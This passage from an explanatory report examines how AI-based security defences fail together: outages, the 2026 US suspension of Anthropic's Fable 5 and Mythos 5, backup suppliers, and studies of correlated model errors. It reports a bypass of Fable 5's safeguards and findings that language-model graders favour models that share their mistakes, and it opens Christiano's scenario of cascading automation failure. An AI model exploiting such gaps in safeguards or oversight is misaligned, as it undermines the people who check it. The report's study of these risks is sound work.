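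CrowdStrike made its first fixes within days. By the end of July 2024 Falcon checked the length of the list before reading from it, and the company's build tools checked that the number of inputs matched. CrowdStrike also began releasing detection rules in stages and gave customers control over when and where to install them. A hospital can now install new rules on a few office computers before installing them on the machines in its intensive care unit. But if most customers chose to wait, fewer machines would reveal a fault early.

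Security companies agreed with Microsoft to release all their product updates gradually and monitor them for problems. Microsoft is also developing ways for security products to run outside the kernel, where a crash would be less likely to bring down the computer. It planned a private trial with some of those companies for July 2025, according to its *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). CIO Dive describes the redesign as difficult and says Microsoft and its partners have said little about it publicly. CrowdStrike said after its outage that a robust security product still needed kernel access for some functions, because that access lets the product see and block attacks that an ordinary program might miss.

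### The case for central updates

When one supplier's update breaks many customers' systems, the supplier can often repair them all at once. On 5 December, Cloudflare's network recovered about a minute after engineers reversed the change. If every website had run its own copy of the faulty software, thousands of teams would each have had to find and fix the bug, and some would have taken days.

Central updates also protect organisations that are slow to protect themselves. When the React flaw became public, Cloudflare could start blocking attacks on its customers' sites before the customers had installed a patch. This benefit is large because maintainers and network operators already struggle to keep up with patches, and it arises far more often than a global outage. The November outage lasted about three hours, or 0.03% of a year. A small company running its own filter could easily lose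 more time than that to its own mistakes, though its outages would rarely coincide with everyone else's.

The argument supports central updates more than instant ones. A supplier can test a file for five minutes and still protect customers far sooner than most could protect themselves. Cloudflare has since argued, in a blog post about Project Glasswing, that the architecture around a flaw matters more than the speed of the patch.

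Fast central repair also works only if machines can still receive the fix. Cloudflare's servers could still receive files, so one good file restored most of the network. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, but someone had to visit or otherwise gain direct access to each crashed computer. Microsoft has since developed Quick Machine Recovery, which is meant to repair such computers remotely.

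## How a supplier or government can withdraw a defence

An organisation can also lose a defence that still works. Many newer defences use a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's computers and processes customers' requests over the internet. Customers have no copy of their own, so they lose the defence if the supplier stops providing access.

A supplier might stop providing a model because a government orders it to, the model behaved dangerously in testing, the supplier is in a dispute with the customer, or it wants to retire an old model. A bank that trains an ordinary fraud model and runs it on its own machines faces none of these risks. The risks mainly concern large language models, which few banks could build themselves, so they grow as AI agents take over investigation, triage and patching.

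If a supplier pauses a model for safety reasons, the effect on customers depends on what the pause covers. Pausing training leaves the existing service running. If the supplier pauses tool use, such as searching databases or running code, the model can still answer questions, but an agent that investigates fraud alerts can no longer fetch the account history it needs.

Suppliers usually give notice before retiring a model, but the replacement can still cause trouble. Suppose a supplier hosts the fraud model in the earlier example, which raises 4,995 false alerts per million payments. Its replacement catches just as many frauds but, at the same threshold, flags 1% of genuine payments instead of 0.5%. False alerts rise to 9,990, and a team sized to review 6,000 payments immediately falls behind. The bank needs time to choose a new threshold before the supplier retires the old model.

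### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model, and three days later neither was available. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders, could use it.

Anthropic received the US Commerce Department's order at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the US and those working for Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order was an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. The law firm calls this use of export controls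 unprecedented.

Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, including Americans, because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. All other Claude models stayed available. In Breaking Defense's *How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said he was using one of the two models at five o'clock and found it offline at eight. He thinks the administration must have known that a complete shutdown was the company's only option.

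### What the government feared and what Anthropic disputed

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy Anthropic's models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The administration also says Anthropic failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

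Days earlier, the White House had asked Anthropic to cut off SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, over alleged ties to China. Anthropic complied immediately, according to a Wired report cited in Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom denies the ties. The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* cites a Washington Post report that the affair made the administration less confident that Anthropic could manage sensitive technology.

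If officials believed that a hostile agency could soon use a powerful hacking tool, they had good reason to act before they finished investigating. They could later lift a mistaken suspension, but might not be able to undo the damage from an attack on a power grid.

Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had described only a narrow bypass, and only verbally. It said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model had identified a few minor flaws that were already known. Hundreds of millions of people used the product, and Anthropic argued that recalling it on those grounds would set a standard that, if applied to every company, would essentially stop all new releases. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

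In later tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws described in Amazon's report (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). This is strong evidence against the claim that the bypass exposed something uniquely dangerous, but weaker evidence that nobody could have taken the bypass further. It also comes from the company that wanted to redeploy the product.

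The legal basis for the order was also uncertain. Export-control experts told Reuters that the regulations don't cover remote access, which is how customers normally use AI models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order. Other suppliers therefore had to rely on leaks and Anthropic's account to learn what might bring them a similar order.

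### Which defenders lost access

The South Korean members of Glasswing, including Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and the government's Korea Internet & Security Agency, lost a defence they were about to adopt. They had joined about ten days earlier and received their login credentials but had not begun to use the model actively, according to *US export controls on Mythos put South Korea's Project Glasswing membership in jeopardy* (Shin, 2026).

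In early June, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had an offer of access to Anthropic's Mythos model and was still negotiating the terms, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. After the US order, ENISA learned that it would not get access, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

Why Times, a Korean news site, lists NATO among Glasswing's members, but public reports don't establish that NATO was using Mythos 5. If it was, it would have lost access like everyone else.

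Some American companies kept access to Mythos Preview, an older version that Glasswing members had received in April. The networking company Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos confirmed that they could still use it. The order didn't explicitly mention Mythos Preview, according to National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access*. The Next Web reported that it was unclear how Anthropic decided who could keep access.

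US agencies seem to have lost some access too. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, was using Mythos in April, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Two anonymous sources in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) said parts of the agency had lost Mythos 5, and one said the agency might still have access to earlier versions. Breaking Defense also reported that the NSA's preview version was probably unaffected. But The Economist's defence editor, citing a US official, said the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, had lost Mythos because they were authorised to use it through Glasswing.

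The NSA most likely lost access to the newest model and kept an older one for at least some of its work. An order meant to protect national security had therefore taken a tool from some of the people who test the security of US government networks.

### How access returned

On 26 June, two weeks after the order, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic describes these organisations as American. Axios reports that the permission covered their foreign employees, which removed the need to check each user's nationality. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

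The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it became unavailable. It had an additional filter that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A company that used Fable 5 to help write patches would have needed to check whether it still worked as well for that task.

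Foreign defenders waited longer, even though the formal controls had ended. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government about access for Glasswing's international partners. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, 90 days after the order, according to the Bloomberg report *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (Business Standard, 2026). Some of that delay came from talks about access terms, which had begun before the order. It is unclear when the South Korean members regained access.

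A defender with access to one version of a model can't assume that it will get the next. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. According to a person familiar with the matter, neither did the UK's AI institute, which was one of the first organisations outside the US to test the original Mythos.

### What the suspension cost defenders

There appears to be no public evidence that the suspension led to a successful attack or delayed a particular patch, though people in the industry voiced fears about its effects. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former US deputy national cyber director, said defenders had limited time to prepare before attackers made full use of such models, and that the restriction shortened that time further.

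Any harm would be hard to detect, because a team that finds a flaw two weeks late can't easily tell whether an intruder found it in the meantime. But the harm was probably small. Nobody had used Mythos 5 for more than three days outside testing, so no team's skills had decayed from relying on it. Glasswing's members also had thousands of earlier findings still to check and repair, which they could do without the model.

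Defenders also had other models, but public reports say little about which ones they used during the suspension. South Korean companies stayed in contact with Anthropic, and the country's science ministry discussed a response with other parts of the government, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation*. The EU opened talks with the White House, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

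About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that the order had taken "the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government. They also argued that models like Mythos are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Tom's Hardware. That is a reasonable objection to the controls, but it also implies that defenders could get much of the same help elsewhere.

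A similar suspension could do far more damage in a few years. The invented bank in the earlier example would lose £400 million a year without its AI, so it could tolerate being without it for only about five and a half days a year on average. A 19-day suspension would use up almost three and a half years of that allowance.

### Six months' notice or none

At the end of February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government was ending its own use as a customer, unlike in June, when it stopped a supplier from serving others.

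The February order allowed six months to phase out the technology. Breaking Defense interprets this as a tacit admission that some defence agencies had come to depend on Claude for writing code quickly and, reportedly, for military planning. The NSA's use of Mythos during the phase-out also suggests dependence, although an agency may want the best tool even if it could work without it. In June a presidential memorandum told agencies to end contracts with uncooperative AI companies but allowed strictly limited waivers where national security required them.

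The value of notice depends on how long an organisation takes to switch. If switching takes *T* days, the supplier gives *N* days' notice and the suspension lasts *D* days, the organisation goes without its AI for

min(D, max(0, T − N)) days.

A company that needs 30 days to connect and test another model loses no protection if it gets six months' notice. If it gets no notice, it loses that protection for all 19 days of a suspension like June's, because the original model returns before the replacement is ready. A company that can switch in two days loses it for only two. Nobody knew on 12 June how long the suspension would last, so even the slower company would have had to start switching at once.

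### A second supplier

An organisation can guard against withdrawal by keeping a contract with a second supplier and regularly testing that supplier's model. This works well against a dispute or a model's retirement, which usually affects only one supplier, but less well against a government with authority over both.

On the day Mythos 5 began to return, OpenAI limited public access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the administration, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from the Office of Senator Gillibrand. A company that had planned to replace Anthropic's newest model with OpenAI's might therefore have been unable to use either. Older models from both companies were still available and may have been good enough for much defensive work.

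Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 4% chance each year of an order that covers every US supplier, and that each supplier also has a 6% chance of withdrawing its model for reasons of its own. If withdrawals in the same year overlap, the chance of having no model at some point in the year is:

| Suppliers | Chance of losing them all |
|---|---|
| One US supplier | 9.8% |
| Two US suppliers | 4.3% |
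| Three US suppliers | 4.0% |
| One US supplier and one abroad with the same total risk | 1.0% |

A second US supplier more than halves the risk, but a third reduces it almost no further. A foreign supplier helps much more because the same order doesn't apply to it, as long as its own government doesn't act at the same time. But a bank may have good reasons not to send its customers' data abroad, and a second model can share the first one's weaknesses.

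Besides granting the right to use the second model, a contract has to ensure that the company's instructions, data connections and thresholds work with it, and that the supplier has enough computing capacity to take on new work. If a popular model suddenly disappears, thousands of other customers will be trying to switch at the same time.

### Models that run on the defender's own computers

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. An organisation that has done so can keep running the model after its developer withdraws it or goes bankrupt. A government could still make using the model illegal, but it couldn't switch it off remotely in an evening.

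Capability is the main difficulty. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense in June that open versions of the capabilities in Anthropic's latest models would exist within "a few months, at most". He gave no measurements to support this forecast.

In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, could find the same flaws that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding, and could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Open models may therefore already be adequate for some routine security work. The tests don't show whether they match Mythos 5 at its hardest tasks because, according to Anthropic, the bypass never exposed those abilities.

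An open-weight fallback can be useful even if it is worse than the model it replaces. If the first bank loses £4 million a year with its hosted model and would lose £7 million with a local one, the local model is still an improvement on the £10 million a year it lost before AI. Whether the fallback is worth having depends on the cost of hardware, staff and regular tests. If the bank waits for a suspension before buying the hardware, installing the fallback may take longer than the suspension lasts.

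Open models also help attackers, who can remove the safeguards and run the models without anyone watching for misuse. Defenders who rely on an open model are protected from a sudden order to withdraw it, but no government or company could recall the model if it turned out to be dangerous.

### National capacity

The June order showed other countries that access to an American model depends on the US government as well as the supplier. Shin reports that Ha Jung-woo, a former AI adviser to South Korea's president, wrote that countries should cooperate globally but "must also have their own capabilities for when things go wrong". The European Commission stressed technological sovereignty and said restrictions must not discriminate against partners, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*.

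National capacity would stop a foreign government from withdrawing a defence, but the country's own government could still do so. The US has more of this capacity than any other country, and parts of the NSA still lost access to Mythos 5, which has a US supplier, because of a decision made in Washington.

A country may be able to protect itself from foreign orders by keeping computers and trained staff ready to run an open model for its hospitals, power companies and banks. This would be much cheaper than developing a leading model like Mythos, though the open model would probably be less capable. An alliance could share the cost, but its members would have to agree on who may use the model and who may turn it off.

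### Stopping a dangerous model without disarming defenders

A government that can halt a dangerous model can also take it away from defenders. If it guarantees that defenders can keep using the model, it can't stop every risk the model poses. Giving access only to trusted organisations reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it.

Suppose 200 organisations have guaranteed access, and each has a 1% chance a year of letting an attacker steal a working login. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87% a year. With 50 organisations it is about 39%. A supplier could limit the damage by watching for unusual requests and closing stolen accounts quickly, but to do that it must be able to cut off a defender without warning. Governments will also disagree about whom to trust, as the dispute over SK Telecom showed.

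Nationality is a poor basis for deciding who keeps access. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* notes that the June order did nothing about American cybercriminals but shut out French or British defenders who protected critical infrastructure. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) also notes that the ban covered cyber defenders in partner countries. The strongest argument for the rule is that the government needed something it could apply the same day and had no agreed list of trusted foreign organisations to use instead.

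Anthropic itself supports giving the government the power to block unsafe models, through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. In their letter, the senators accept that there may have been real security concerns, but warn that even justified interventions can do wider harm if the standards are opaque or unpredictable. A published procedure could let vetted defenders keep using an older model while officials investigate the newest one. Cisco and Dragos kept access to an older model, Mythos Preview, in June, apparently because the order didn't mention it.

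An older model wouldn't be a safe substitute if it had the same dangerous ability as the new one, because the government would have to withdraw both. Defenders would then need something that neither the supplier nor the government could switch off.

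## Why separate AI defences fail together

A second AI defence helps only when it catches attacks that the original misses. Suppose a bank runs its own fraud detector beside one that it buys from a supplier, and each misses 5% of attacks. If their errors are independent, both miss 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. But two detectors often struggle with the same frauds. For detectors that each miss a share *p* of attacks, the share that gets past both is

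P(both miss) = p² + r × p × (1 − p).

Here *r* is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if a miss by one detector does not make a miss by the other more likely, and 1 if both always miss the same attacks. At *r* = 0.3, both miss about 1.7% of attacks, nearly seven times as many as if their errors were independent.

The bank's own detector lets through 500 of 10,000 attacks. Adding an independent detector from the supplier would reduce that to 25, but adding one whose misses have a correlation of 0.3 with the bank's would reduce it only to about 168. The correlated detector would still stop two-thirds of the attacks that beat the bank's own system, so it may be worth buying, but a bank that assumed independence would badly underestimate its losses.

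Assuming that two detectors fail independently produces a larger relative error as the detectors improve. If each misses 1% of attacks and their failures are independent, both would miss 0.01% of attacks. At the same correlation of 0.3, both would miss about 0.31%, or 31 times as many.

### A thousand banks with the same average

Correlation also matters between institutions. If 1,000 banks use separate detectors, each with a 1% chance of failing badly in any year, an average of ten detectors will fail each year. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation (a measure of how much the number varies from year to year) is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, and the chance of more than 20 failures in a year is below 0.2%.

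If all 1,000 banks instead share one detector with the same 1% chance of failure, the average is still ten failures a year. But in 99 years out of 100 no bank loses its protection, and in the remaining year all 1,000 do. The standard deviation is about 99.

Most real cases would fall in between. If every pair of banks has the same correlation *r*, the variance is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 × (1 + 999*r*), which gives these results:

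| Correlation between any two banks | Average failures a year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 55 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 |

A correlation of only 0.01 would make almost no difference to a bank with two detectors, but it more than triples the standard deviation across 1,000 banks.

The average is misleading because institutions can help one another only if most of them are still working. Suppose the banks pay for an emergency team of investigators that can support 20 banks at once. The team would almost never run short if the banks had independent detectors, but if they all shared one, it would have nothing to do for decades and then leave 980 banks without help when that detector failed.

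### Where shared errors come from

The simplest cause of shared failure is a common supplier. If 300 banks use the same detector, they share its blind spots. But products from different suppliers can also make the same errors, because they may run on the same base model, a large general-purpose model that companies adapt for particular tasks. A bank could buy an anti-fraud agent from one company and an email filter from another without knowing that both rely on the same language model.

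Training data can also make detectors alike. If every developer trains on the same confirmed fraud cases, a scam that victims rarely report will be missing from all of their models. Threat feeds, the lists of malicious addresses, files and accounts that defenders share, can have a similar effect. They let one victim warn thousands of others, but an attacker who isn't on the list gets past everyone who relies on it, and a wrong entry can block an honest business everywhere the list is used.

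In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) distinguishes systematic weaknesses from systemic ones. A systematic weakness arises when people or machines repeat the same mistake in many places. For example, if developers copy faulty code from a popular teaching website, the flaw appears in many unrelated programs. A systemic weakness arises when many organisations depend on one component, so that its failure affects them all.

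Lohn argues that AI could make systematic weaknesses more common, because an AI agent can learn the same faulty code as a human developer and then write a much larger share of the world's software. But defenders could instruct AI systems to vary their designs, which is hard to arrange among thousands of human developers. AI could likewise increase or reduce systemic weaknesses. A few dominant AI providers would make the internet more centralised, whereas small models that run on local devices would make many systems less dependent on the network.

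### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Engineers tried to build systems that fail independently long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority answer. The method depends on the versions rarely making the same mistake.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave students at two American universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and wrote 27 programs. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million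 random cases.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two cases.

Even programs that rarely fail can fail on the same cases. A program written by a student in Virginia failed on 323 of a million cases. Another, written by a student in California, was correct more than 99.9% of the time overall but failed on all 323 of those cases.

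The programmers hadn't copied from one another, but some had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds its results. Others forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that ordinary testing may remove unusual mistakes more easily than common ones, which would leave programs with the errors they share.

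The experiment covered one small program written mostly by people with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method might be less reliable than calculations that assume independent failures predict, not that it was useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language on the original specification, and 48 produced a program that passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

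Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. About two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, so a clearer specification might have prevented more of them than a greater variety of AI models.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reported a broader test and found a smaller benefit. Groups of five AI-written programs achieved only 44% of the gain in reliability they would have had if their errors were independent. The figure fell below 30% when all five came from the same model. Using different models therefore helped, but the errors were still far from independent.

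*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies this concern to security. If a company uses one family of models to write its software, defend it and search it for flaws, the searching model may miss the same flaws that the others introduced or failed to guard against. Every stage would then appear to succeed, and the company could mistake three results from similar models for three independent checks.

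### Language models with the same wrong answers

Large tests of language models also find shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. On one set of questions, each with three wrong options, pairs drawn from 71 models matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, where most questions had ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

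When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also gave the same wrong answer more often, even when their companies and architectures differed. In one case, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

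Random guessing is a low standard for comparison. A good multiple-choice question has tempting wrong answers, so two people who never met would probably also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. The 60% is also not the *r* in the formula for two detectors. A fraud detector that misses an attack can give only one wrong answer, "genuine", so two detectors that both miss it always match. The bank needs to know how often both are wrong about the same payment.

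Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that is closer to *r*. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if they were independent:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

For example, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions, because both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence and which wrong answer it ranks highest. But for two equally accurate detectors that only label attacks as "fraud" or "genuine", κ equals *r*.

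Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models, divided into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. More capable models tended to make more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The study can't establish the cause, and it covers only multiple-choice tests.

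In the same study, language models that graded other models' answers gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A bank that asks a language model to approve a fraud agent's decisions may therefore get the least help with the errors that the two share.

Other tasks produce similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. Some of the correlation must come from events nobody could have foreseen. Those events would surprise people too, so they are unlikely to explain the whole gap unless the questions were unusually unpredictable.

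*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.59 between different models. At that level, averaging 30 estimates is about as useful as averaging 1.65 independent ones, because the effective number is 30/(1 + 29*r*). Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than models from different families. Buying from another company may therefore diversify errors less than a buyer would expect.

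### Hard cases or shared blind spots

Some of this similarity may come from the questions rather than the models, since models can look alike simply because they all get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the data Kim and colleagues had used, this time estimating each question's difficulty. Once they allowed for it, the correlations shrank substantially, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

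But the method Jo and colleagues used can also hide real similarity. When they looked only at OpenAI's models, they found almost no correlation beyond what difficulty explained. The correlation appeared when they added models from other companies. If every model in a study shares a blind spot, the questions in that blind spot look hard, and the analysis attributes the shared errors to the questions. They could not tell which explanation was correct for their data on about 71 models. They also proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement.

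Two detectors can miss many of the same attacks even if they share nothing, because some attacks are hard for both. In an invented example, 90% of attacks are easy, and each detector misses 1% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each detector misses 41% of those, so each misses 5% overall. The detectors' errors are independent within each group. About 1.7% of all attacks get past both detectors, which is almost the same result as a correlation of 0.3 between their errors would produce.

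A bank can estimate how many attacks will get through without knowing why its detectors fail together. As Knight and Leveson put it, "it does not matter why programs fail on the same input". But the cause matters when the bank decides what to do next. In the example, a third unrelated detector would catch 59% of the hard attacks that beat the other two, reducing the share that gets past all three to about 0.7%. If the correlation came from a shared base model, a third detector built on the same model might catch almost none of them, while one built differently might catch most.

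Separate models can often be made to err in different ways. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many prediction problems have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. But ordinary training often doesn't produce this variety unless developers aim for it. A bank that asks suppliers only for accuracy will probably get less variety than it could have had at the same accuracy.

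### From test questions to stolen cards

None of these studies measured how often two fraud or intrusion detectors miss the same attack. Their evidence is most relevant to language-model agents that investigate alerts, review code or judge suspicious messages, and much less relevant to the scoring models that decide most card payments. Such a scoring model may not use a language model, and a bank may train it on its own customers' transactions, which differ from another bank's.

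Fraud detectors could still be more alike than language models are. Many banks look at the same few facts about a payment and learn from the frauds that customers report, and fraudsters often attack several banks at once. These are reasons to expect the detectors' failures to be correlated, but they don't show whether the correlation is 0.05 or 0.5.

A bank with two detectors could easily measure the correlation between their misses, *r*, by running both on the same recent frauds. Suppose that of 1,000 confirmed cases, each detector misses 50, including 17 that both miss. Then *r* is (0.017 − 0.0025)/0.0475, or about 0.3. The estimate will be too low if attacks that beat both detectors are less likely to be discovered, which is a bigger problem for intrusions than for card fraud.

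The bank should repeat the test whenever either supplier changes its base model. Two detectors that were fairly independent last year might become almost identical if both suppliers switch to the same new model, even as each supplier truthfully reports that its accuracy has improved.

### Attackers and the shared gap

A test on past attacks underestimates the danger because attackers react to defences. A criminal who finds a gap in a detector will send more attacks through it.

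Sharing a detector also makes it more profitable to search for a weakness. Suppose it costs a criminal group £500,000 to find a weakness, and the group can then steal £20,000 from each bank that has it. If every bank has a different detector with different weaknesses, the search loses money. If 1,000 banks use the same detector, the group could steal up to £20 million. If the banks use separate detectors but 5% of the others share the weakness found in one, the group could still steal about £1 million, which is enough to justify the search.

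Criminals can learn which attacks detectors miss, so the correlation between two detectors' failures in quiet times can be a poor guide to how often they fail together under attack. Suppose two detectors miss the same 1.7% of ordinary attacks, and criminals then learn to make half of their attacks resemble those cases. The share that gets past both detectors rises to about 51%, even though neither detector has changed. Real criminals would rarely find the gap so precisely, but finding part of it would still let more attacks through.

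AI systems may also share weaknesses that come from the technology itself rather than any particular product. Lohn notes that they all tend to be open to manipulation in the same ways. This gives defenders a reason to keep some controls that don't use AI, although its effect on the balance between attackers and defenders is uncertain because attackers use AI systems too.

A shared detector has one large advantage against a reused attack, because the supplier can fix it for every bank at once. If the criminals reach ten banks a day and the supplier closes the gap after three days, they hit about 30 of the 1,000 banks. If each bank had a separate detector with the same weakness, the attack might work for months. The advantage depends on how quickly somebody notices the attack. A theft from all 1,000 banks in one night would be over before the supplier could act.

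### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse decisions

Algorithmic monoculture means that many organisations make decisions with the same system. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy fields planted with a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing a system can make results worse even in ordinary years, whereas the farming comparison suggests better results in ordinary years at the risk of a rare disaster.

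In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each can use its own imperfect ranking or a more accurate ranking from a shared algorithm. The firms choose in random order, and the second hires the highest-ranked candidate left on its list. Under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some level of accuracy for the algorithm at which both firms prefer to use it, although both would hire better people on average if neither did.

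The argument has three steps:

1. If the algorithm is only as accurate as a firm's own ranking, the firm that chooses later does better with its own. An independent ranking brings new information, while the shared one repeats any mistake that has already pushed a good candidate down the list.
2. As the algorithm becomes more accurate, a firm whose rival uses it eventually reaches a point where it is indifferent between the two rankings.
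3. At that point, the firm would be better off if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival would more often leave a good candidate behind. So both firms would do better with their own rankings. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, each firm will choose it whatever the other does, and both end up worse off.

This theorem doesn't transfer directly to fraud detection. The third step works because two firms can't hire the same person, but banks don't compete for a limited supply of frauds to catch.

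A similar conflict can arise when a shared detector is more reliable than the ones it replaces. Suppose each of 1,000 banks has its own detector with a 1.2% chance of failing in a year, and a popular shared detector has a 1% chance. Each bank reduces its own risk by switching. If they all switch, the average number of failures falls from 12 to 10 a year, but the banks now face a 1% chance each year of all losing detection at once. One bank keeping its own detector would do little to reduce that shared risk.

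Even in hiring, theorists disagree about how much harm to expect. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss in one type of hiring market and concluded that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The theory therefore shows only that a better shared algorithm can do harm, not that it usually does.

### What financial regulators fear

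Financial regulators share the concern. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the world's major economies, said the main risks from AI in finance included dependence on a few AI suppliers and greater correlation in markets. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a shared weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks.

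These warnings mainly concern lending and trading, where similar models might lead banks to make the same bad loans or sell the same assets at once. When banks sell together, they push prices down and make one another's losses worse. But banks that miss the same fraud lose money separately, at least until customers lose confidence or the banks compete for the same emergency help. Regulators also described what could happen but did not measure how often banks' AI systems fail together.

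Counting suppliers could mislead regulators, because ten suppliers whose products run on one base model provide less variety than three with different models. Regulators would learn more by asking banks which base models, training data and threat feeds their detectors use. They would learn even more by running several banks' detectors on the same set of attacks, though that set would need careful protection because it would be valuable to criminals.

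### Christiano's scenario of a spreading failure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines a much more extreme case, in which society has handed so many important tasks to AI systems that it could no longer recover if many of them failed together. He calls such a joint failure a correlated automation failure.

The failure begins with a local shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems face conditions unlike those in their training and behave badly. This makes the disturbance larger, so more systems face unfamiliar conditions and fail too. Frightened people then make further mistakes.

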